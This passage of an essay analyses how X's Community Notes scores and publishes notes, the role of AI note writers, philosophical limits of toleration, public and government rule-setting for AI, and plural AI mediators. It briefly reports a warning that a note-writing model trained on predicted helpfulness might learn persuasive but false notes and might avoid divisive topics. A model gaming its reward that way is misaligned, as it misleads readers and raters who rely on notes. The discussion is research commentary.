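where a helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The overall mean is $\mu$, and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The positions of the rater and the note on the line are $f_u$ and $f_n$. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, so it absorbs the extra approval that a note gets from its own camp. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, and X bases publication on it.

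Suppose someone posts that no country lets 16-year-olds vote. Note A calls this a lie meant to keep young people from voting, and adds that Austria lets them vote. Note B says only that 16-year-olds can vote in Austria. To simplify the arithmetic, this example sets the mean and every rater's leniency to zero, and places left-wing raters at −1 and right-wing raters at +1.

| | Left raters | Right raters | Average if 80% are on the left | Helpfulness score |
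|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Note A's ratings fit a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a position of −0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for raters on the left and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for raters on the right. Note B's ratings fit a helpfulness score of 0.7 and a position of 0. Note A has the higher average rating only because most raters are on the left. Its helpfulness score would still be 0.5 if only 20% of raters were on the left.

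*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current requirements of Core, X's main scoring model. A note must have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. (The scores in the example are not comparable with 0.40, because the real model first subtracts a mean and a leniency term that the example sets to zero.) *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes other models that X runs alongside Core for newly added regions, languages other than English and certain topics. In November 2025 X added another, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings.

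Core also holds back notes that few people have rated. In effect, each note starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If a note has $k$ real ratings, and $\bar r$ is the score it would approach with unlimited ratings of the same kind, then

$$i_n=\bar r\,\frac{k}{k+9}.$$

A note whose score would eventually settle at 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.5 needs 36. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also leaves good notes waiting for more ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met all of Core's requirements except the score, and a third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few. Many will never get more, because volunteers have moved on to newer posts.

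### A second line of disagreement

Two people can vote for the same party and still disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. X's model gives each person only one position, so it cannot represent their party preference and their trust in the agency separately. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested how much this matters by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, with two positions for each rater and note.

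Adding a second line always helps a model fit its training data, so the researchers tested its predictions on ratings they had held back. The second line reduced the error by 6.0%, while a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This label is a guess based on the notes' topics, since nobody asked the raters what they trust, and part of the pattern may reflect region or language.

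X seldom publishes notes that unite left and right but divide people along the second line. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters politically, and sorted them into fifths by their distance from the middle of the second line. X had published 71.5% of the nearest fifth and 11.7% of the furthest. Some of the unpublished notes may be worse than the published ones. The unpublished notes also have low helpfulness scores in the two-line model, so adding a line without changing the publication rule would not get them published. X would have to either require agreement across both lines and publish even fewer notes, or accept agreement across either line and publish more notes that one group rejects.

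Writers also tend to take sides: in the same analysis, 71.2% of notes fell in their author's own political camp, compared with 50% expected by chance, though some of this may arise because people write and rate on the same topics. One-sided writing does little harm if the raters are numerous and balanced. But the most active 10% of raters cast 61.5% of the ratings, so the approval that gets a note published comes largely from enthusiasts on opposing sides, who may not think like the wider public.

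Agreement is also rarest on topics with the highest political stakes. X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza.

### When one side rejects a true note

With Community Notes, X tolerates the original post by leaving it up and putting a note beside it, which Mill would have preferred to deleting it. Publishing a note that both camps find helpful takes no toleration in Forst's sense, because neither camp has to put up with something it objects to. Toleration would matter for a note that one camp dislikes but has reason to accept, and X usually hides such notes.

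If right-wing raters decide that even Note B helps the campaign for votes at 16 and mark it unhelpful, the public will probably never see it, even though it is true and politely worded. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation had not won enough agreement to be published. Readers may assume that a post without a note is accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

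Organised groups can exploit the need for agreement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted a baseless story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note lost its status. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused this, but the journalists found at least twenty similar appeals.

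There is still a good argument for applying the rule to notes, because a note appears under somebody else's post with the platform's apparent backing. It is fair to ask that people on both sides could accept it. The same reasoning supports seeking equal approval of a chatbot's answers. The argument is much weaker for people's own posts. Andreou and Sirivianos note that researchers now propose bridging for recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed. In the voting-age debate, such a feed might put a post praising citizenship lessons above every post that argues for 16 or for 18. Mouffe's adversaries could still speak, but their posts would be hard to find. A platform could avoid this by using bridging for notes and a limited share of the feed, leaving room elsewhere for people who argue a side.

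X could also make more use of the tags that raters can attach to explain their ratings, which include one for incorrect information. If raters on one side mark a note unhelpful but few of them tag it as incorrect, they may dislike the note without disputing its accuracy. X could show such notes behind a label saying that raters disagree about them. Partisans would probably learn to use the "incorrect" tag more often, so someone would have to check the sources of at least a sample of notes.

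### Publishing by precedent

X publishes only about one note in ten, and Laprevotte reports that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post already have. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the ratings behind it are stronger than those behind notes X has published before. For each side of the political divide, the method measures the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre.

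To qualify, a new note must do at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X published earlier. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and no note that X rejected may match or beat it on all eight measures. It must still pass these tests when one extra strongly hostile rating is added to either side. The earlier notes can be on any subject, so a note about Austria's voting age could qualify because X once published five weaker-rated notes about scams.

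Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, compared with the 91,670 that X published. X also published 69,074 of the rule's selections, but a median of 0.9 hours later than the rule would have. It did not publish the other 35,945. To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from volunteers to whom X had shown notes at random. The volunteers rated the notes that only the rule would have published helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as the notes that only X published (86.5%) but below the average for everything X published (90.8%).

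The rule would mainly help notes that few raters object to. A typical addition had 6.4% unhelpful ratings, compared with 15.0% for a typical note that X published and the rule rejected. Note B, rejected by one camp, would stay hidden under either system. Because the rule takes both its precedents and its two camps from X's model, it also leaves out the second line of disagreement.

Used alongside X's system, it would make notes harder for attackers to suppress but easier for them to get published. In simulated attacks, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

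### Notes written by AI

Automated writers have made the shortage of ratings worse by proposing many more notes. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were producing 50.3% of the notes the public saw, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own Community Writer alone produced 52%, Miller and colleagues report. X labels AI notes for raters, and only people can rate them.

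People across the political spectrum seem to like these notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all marked a larger share of the AI notes as helpful. On the scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Another version of their model implies that people far enough to the right preferred the human notes.

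X nevertheless published a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, 13.1% compared with 18.0%. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

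The raters' tags suggest why. They called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% compared with 22.3%) and praised their sources more often. The AI writer cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, while human writers cited it in 1.6% of theirs and tended to link to other posts on X instead. Someone who distrusts mainstream news might not count this as an improvement, and the study did not sort raters by their trust in news, only by their position on X's political scale. Raters also tagged AI notes as unnecessary more often (36.6% compared with 25.7%), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

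### Learning to be inoffensive

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, a group of academics and members of X's team, proposed training AI note writers with a reward model that predicts how different kinds of people would rate a note and combines the predictions into an expected helpfulness score. They warned that a writer trained only to raise this score would settle on an "optimally inoffensive" style and might learn to write notes that are persuasive but false. To counter this, they suggested also rewarding some notes for being unusual.

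They defend AI writing mainly on the grounds that people remain the judges, arguing that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, regardless of who writes them. Raters can stop a bad note, but like the members of a Habermas Machine group, they choose only among the options they are shown, and the Community Writer selects those options using predicted approval.

The software starts by predicting which posts are likely to end up with a published note. X trained one of its two writing models on what raters had found helpful before, and a separate model discards drafts that raters would probably reject. Once a note is out, the software checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three, based on those ratings and a forecast of everyone else's.

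Bland wording does little harm to a factual note. Note B loses nothing by leaving out the accusation in Note A. The choice of subject matters more. The Community Writer's first filter discarded 83% of the largest supply of candidate posts. Before filtering, this supply included 73.4% of all the posts on which people had successfully published a note of their own. Afterwards, it included 55.8%, so the filter dropped about a quarter of these posts, where a human note had won agreement. Some were posts that too few people would see, but a model trained to predict agreement will probably also learn to avoid subjects on which agreement is rare.

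X's limits on AI writers also discourage them from covering divisive topics. The number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X publishes minus the number that raters reject, divided by all its notes that have had a fair chance. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A developer whose system wrote about elections and immigration would risk a much smaller allowance than one whose system wrote only about scams.

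People can still write the notes that AI writers avoid. Of the posts with a published note in June 2026, 30% had notes only from people and 42% only from AI. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that volunteers saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. Some surely did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have given up competing with software that usually writes a note first.

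In February 2026, X also launched Collaborative Notes, in which its language model, Grok, drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the revisions made notes more helpful. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. This difference is mostly appropriate for factual notes, provided that Grok can distinguish a value judgement from an inconvenient fact. But only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones, partly because few people rated them.

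A more direct remedy would be to let each AI writer submit some notes on divisive posts without counting them towards its hit rate. Most of these notes would probably fail to win agreement, and rating them would take up volunteers' time. But the raters themselves would decide which notes deserved to appear, instead of a model's prediction of their disagreement settling it in advance.

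## Which views are not tolerated, and who decides

Every AI mediator leaves something out, if only because a summary has to be shorter than the responses behind it. Some exclusions are a matter of principle, and these belong to what Forst calls the rejection component of toleration. Suppose that officials consulting on the voting age receive four responses:

- "No country lets 16-year-olds vote."
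- "Someone should smash the windows of every MP who backs this bill."
- "Immigrants' children should have no say in this consultation."
- "Children should vote from the age of eight."

The first response is false, because Austria lets 16-year-olds vote. The call to smash windows is incitement. The response about immigrants' children denies other people's right to take part. The proposal to let eight-year-olds vote is only unpopular, which is no reason to exclude it.

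Someone who wants to keep the voting age at 18 can still listen to what 16-year-olds think about it, so opposing their right to vote doesn't mean refusing to hear them. If officials treated every argument for a narrower franchise as denying people's standing to be heard, they would have to exclude one side of the debate.

### Popper's paradox

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for limiting tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates even people who want to destroy tolerance, and does not defend itself against them, they may succeed. Popper thought it "most unwise" to suppress intolerant opinions as long as rational argument could counter them and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often cite his paradox as a reason to silence them. He still claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary,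 because their supporters might refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, or answer arguments with "fists or pistols". He also wanted the law to treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, so he did not think a society had to wait for violence before acting.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that a just society may restrict an intolerant group's freedom only when others sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

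Both tests depend on what people are likely to do, which a model can rarely judge from one consultation response. Popper's preference for argument also gives an AI mediator less reason to exclude intolerant claims than a newspaper once had, because a model can easily put a reply beside each one. The summary could include the response about immigrants' children and explain why the consultation is open to them. But the call to smash windows is incitement, and a reply beside it would not protect the MPs.

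### What a model says and what it passes on

A model that states a falsehood misleads its user, but a model that reports how many people believe the falsehood informs them. The same ground for exclusion can therefore justify different rules for a chatbot's own answers and for a summary of what other people wrote. One reasonable set of rules would be this:

| Ground | The model's own answer | A summary of responses |
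|---|---|---|
| Factual falsehood | Correct it | Report how common it is, with a correction |
| Threat or incitement | Refuse to write it | Leave out the wording, say that there were threats, and alert someone who can act |
| Denial of standing | Explain the view if asked, without adopting it | Report it, but go on counting everyone |
| Unpopularity | Include the view where it is relevant | Include it |

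If 400 respondents wrongly think no country lets 16-year-olds vote, a minister can't correct them without learning that they think so. Drafting a letter for someone doesn't fit clearly in either of the two columns, because the model writes the words but the user signs them. An assistant could tell the retired teacher that 16-year-olds can vote in Austria and let her decide what to send, but it should still refuse to write a threat.

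Someone has to write such rules down, because models do not apply consistent limits of their own. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 144 invented scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. The study scored answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, varied most, scoring 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Telling a model to defend individual rights or government authority also changed its scores substantially. The study used machine translation, which may explain some of the difference between languages, but a consultation that accepts responses in several languages should check for such differences.

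### Combining people's limits

In *The Limits of Tolerance*, law professor Alan Miller (2026) models how a community could together set a limit on which views it tolerates. His main example is defamation, where a court must decide which political views are so extreme that attributing them to someone would damage their reputation. He suggests that developers could use the same approach to decide whether a model's answer leans too far left or right.

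If people vote on each political position a chatbot may take, the majority can allow it to lean left or right but not to be moderate. Suppose each person marks the range of positions they find acceptable on a line, with lower numbers further to the left. Ann marks 1 to 6, Ben marks 2 to 3 and Cara marks 4 to 5. Ann and Ben accept 2.5, and Ann and Cara accept 4.5, but only Ann accepts 3.5. The majority therefore permits positions from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, but rejects those in between.

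Ben and Cara both reject 3.5, but Ben thinks it is too far right and Cara thinks it is too far left. Miller's "endpoint rules" count these objections separately. They set the lower limit at the $p$-th lowest of the lower ends that people marked, and the upper limit at the $q$-th highest of the upper ends. Here the lower ends are 1, 2 and 4, and the upper ends are 6, 5 and 3. The most tolerant rule sets $p$ and $q$ to 1 and permits (1,6). With three people, the median rule sets both to 2 and permits (2,5).

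Miller proves that endpoint rules are the only ones that satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Responsiveness: if everyone's new range includes their old one, the new permitted range must include the old one too.
- Anonymity: the result does not depend on who marked which range.
- Continuity: small changes in people's ranges cause only small changes in the result.
- Ordinal neutrality: only the order of the points matters. This suits a political scale, because nobody can say whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6.

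A fifth axiom, direction neutrality, requires the rule to treat left and right alike, which means that $p$ must equal $q$.

A second proof derives the same rules from strategyproofness, which means that nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their range. It also requires anonymity and a condition that if everyone's range shifts by the same amount, so does the result. Averaging people's limits is not strategyproof. If Ben reports an upper end of 2.1 instead of 3 to shut out right-leaning answers, the average upper end falls from 4.67 to 4.37, while the median rule's upper limit stays at 5. The proof assumes that each person has a favourite range and never prefers another range to one that lies between it and the favourite.

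The axioms do not fix the values of $p$ and $q$, which determine how much unpopularity counts against a view. With 1,000 people, the most tolerant rule would let one eccentric set both limits. The median rule would exclude a position that 400 people accept if the other 600 find it too far left. Setting $p$ and $q$ to 50 would permit that position but still prevent a handful of people from widening the range as far as they like.

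Miller's model also uses a better question than preference training does, because people judge what is permissible instead of what they prefer. Miller points out that someone may judge an act permissible even though they would prefer a ban. A rater can show the same tolerance by marking an answer acceptable while thinking it is wrong, but can't express this by only choosing between two answers.

The single scale is the model's main weakness. Limits on a left–right line can exclude only views that people find too extreme, so they can't exclude a falsehood or a threat that comes from the political centre. People also disagree along more than one dimension. Raters on X, for example, seem to divide over trust in institutions as well as party politics. Miller leaves the case of several dimensions open, because ranges there can't be described as simply. In earlier work without any scale, he found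 conditions under which a community can forbid only what every member would forbid, which in a large and diverse society is almost nothing. Even on one line, the result can be strange. If Ann left, the most tolerant rule would permit everything from 2 to 5, including 3.5, which neither Ben nor Cara accepts.

### Rules from the public

Companies write most of the rules for their own models. A small group of developers chose the published principles behind early versions of Anthropic's Claude, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an early attempt to let the public write such principles instead. Its sample of 1,002 US adults matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

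Participants used a version of the voting platform Polis that started with 21 example statements. They submitted 1,127 statements of their own and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant and hateful statements, which left 275. They ranked these by Polis's cross-group score and kept the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own principles. They reworded the ideas as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on these instructions and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's principles.

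The two sets shared about half their concepts. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on them showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. The two models did not measurably differ in which political groups' opinions they reflected best.

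The public wrote the statements, but the researchers decided what to exclude. Moderators removed hateful statements, and a cut-off score removed unpopular ones. The cut-off was about 0.72, which is equivalent to 85% agreement in each of the two clusters Polis had found (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). More than half of the 275 statements scored lower. The researchers chose this cut-off to make the two sets of principles comparable, so it isn't evidence of how much agreement a rule ought to have. A high cut-off is easier to defend for rules that apply to every user than for opinions in a summary, because under Forst's criterion of generality, everyone affected by a rule should be able to share the reasons for it. Huang and colleagues did not ask the public what the model should do when two principles conflict, and left that to the model.

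### Rules for what a government buys

Governments can also set limits by deciding which models to buy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells US agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

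This exception partly separates the views a model presents as its own from those it passes on. A federal employee can request and receive a one-sided argument, and a summary of partisan letters would presumably be acceptable too. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions.

The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the neutrality principle but omits "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summaries of the model and its training, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased output. They may also ask for more, including system prompts and bias test results. If a vendor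 refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, gives a qualified defence of the order. He thinks it is probably constitutional, because the government may choose what it buys and the order does not regulate the rest of a vendor's business. He considers "strong" neutrality, a view from nowhere, unattainable, but thinks a government can reasonably ask for "weak" neutrality, in which a model does not take firm, unsolicited positions on contested issues without making this clear to the user. He thinks the best legal objection is that a developer may not be able to maintain separate models for the government and the public, so the order would indirectly control what everyone gets. He replies that developers can fine-tune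 one base model differently for different customers, and that disclosure is an easy condition to meet. He also warns that the administration could use the rules to punish companies it considers too left-wing.

Critics worry most about that risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). In August 2026 the Center joined EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and two other organisations in objecting to draft contract terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. The draft left terms such as "objectivity" undefined but let the government use its own benchmarks to test compliance. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully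 calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections to the draft.

Forst's criterion of reciprocity supports part of this criticism. The order labels one side's ideas as dogma but none of the other side's, and its preamble lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that should not shape a model. M-26-04 is worded more even-handedly. The paperwork it requires may still reveal little, because its example of a bias test uses pairs of political prompts, and models that scored well on such a test still appealed more to liberals by default.

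The rules are in force. The Department of Energy (2026) wrote them into its contracting guidance in May. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA issued its own clause around the start of October, with some of the changes industry groups had requested, and set it to take effect on 19 October. According to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon told its buyers on 20 October that compliance with the order and M-26-04 is mandatory and gave them template contract language. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

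### Laws that assume other sources

Unlike the American order, which calls for neutrality, European human rights law calls for variety. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that democracy requires not only formal access to broadcasting channels but also "diversity of overall programme content" that reflects the opinions found in society as far as possible. The ruling concerns broadcasting, so it does not oblige a chatbot to present any particular view. The EU's AI Act does not impose that obligation either. It requires representative training data for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but for product safety.

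Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that extending free speech and media law to AI would not work. Free speech law protects people who want to speak, and media law regulates editors' choices, such as by once requiring American broadcasters to present contrasting views. Both assume that different kinds of knowledge already exist and only need a channel to the public. But if people form and phrase their opinions with a model that treats the majority's way of thinking as normal, a minority may gradually lose the views it would have expressed, even though it keeps its right to speak. Abiri and Towfigh therefore want the law to regulate how models are trained, including the choice of data.

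Their warning is plausible, but they overstate how far generative AI is beyond the reach of existing law. They claim that it has no editorial stage to regulate, yet a company's written principles and system prompts are editorial choices, and the US order already requests that vendors disclose some of them. They also claim that later training changes a model's output without altering its underlying knowledge. Even if that is true, in tests on Olmo 3 most of the model's variety disappeared after it had learned to predict text, so rules about later training could do a lot of good. People also still learn from work, family and neighbours, which gives them reasons that did not come from a model. Regulating training data would give governments more power than the US order does, so the critics' fear of political misuse would apply even more strongly.

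### One mediator or several

The European court's phrase "overall programme content" concerns what broadcasting offers as a whole, so no single programme has to include every opinion. By analogy, a country could have several AI mediators with different published limits, which might be run by a trade union, a church and a newspaper. No single company or government would then decide which views are acceptable, and a person whose view one mediator excluded could go to another.

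Competition helps only if the mediators differ, and today's models differ too little. In the study of argument collapse, a typical model prompted for variety recovered about half of people's main arguments. If five such models missed arguments independently, they would together recover about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), but the five models in the study recovered 73.9%. A union and a church that put their own names on the same commercial model would probably add even less variety. To add more, they would need to adapt models with their own members' writing and judgements, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

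If mediators have different rules, users may choose whichever one flatters them, and each camp may stop hearing the other. Someone who wants help writing threats would look for the mediator with the loosest rules. Competition between mediators is therefore a better way to set limits on viewpoints than limits on incitement, for which a common legal minimum makes more sense.

An official consultation cannot leave the choice to users, because the minister needs one account of what people said. She could still have two or three mediators, built on different models, read the same responses. Each would list what it left out, which of the four grounds applied, and how many responses were affected. If one mediator left out a call for voting at age eight because it took it as a joke, and another reported it as a serious proposal, an official would read the original responses and decide.
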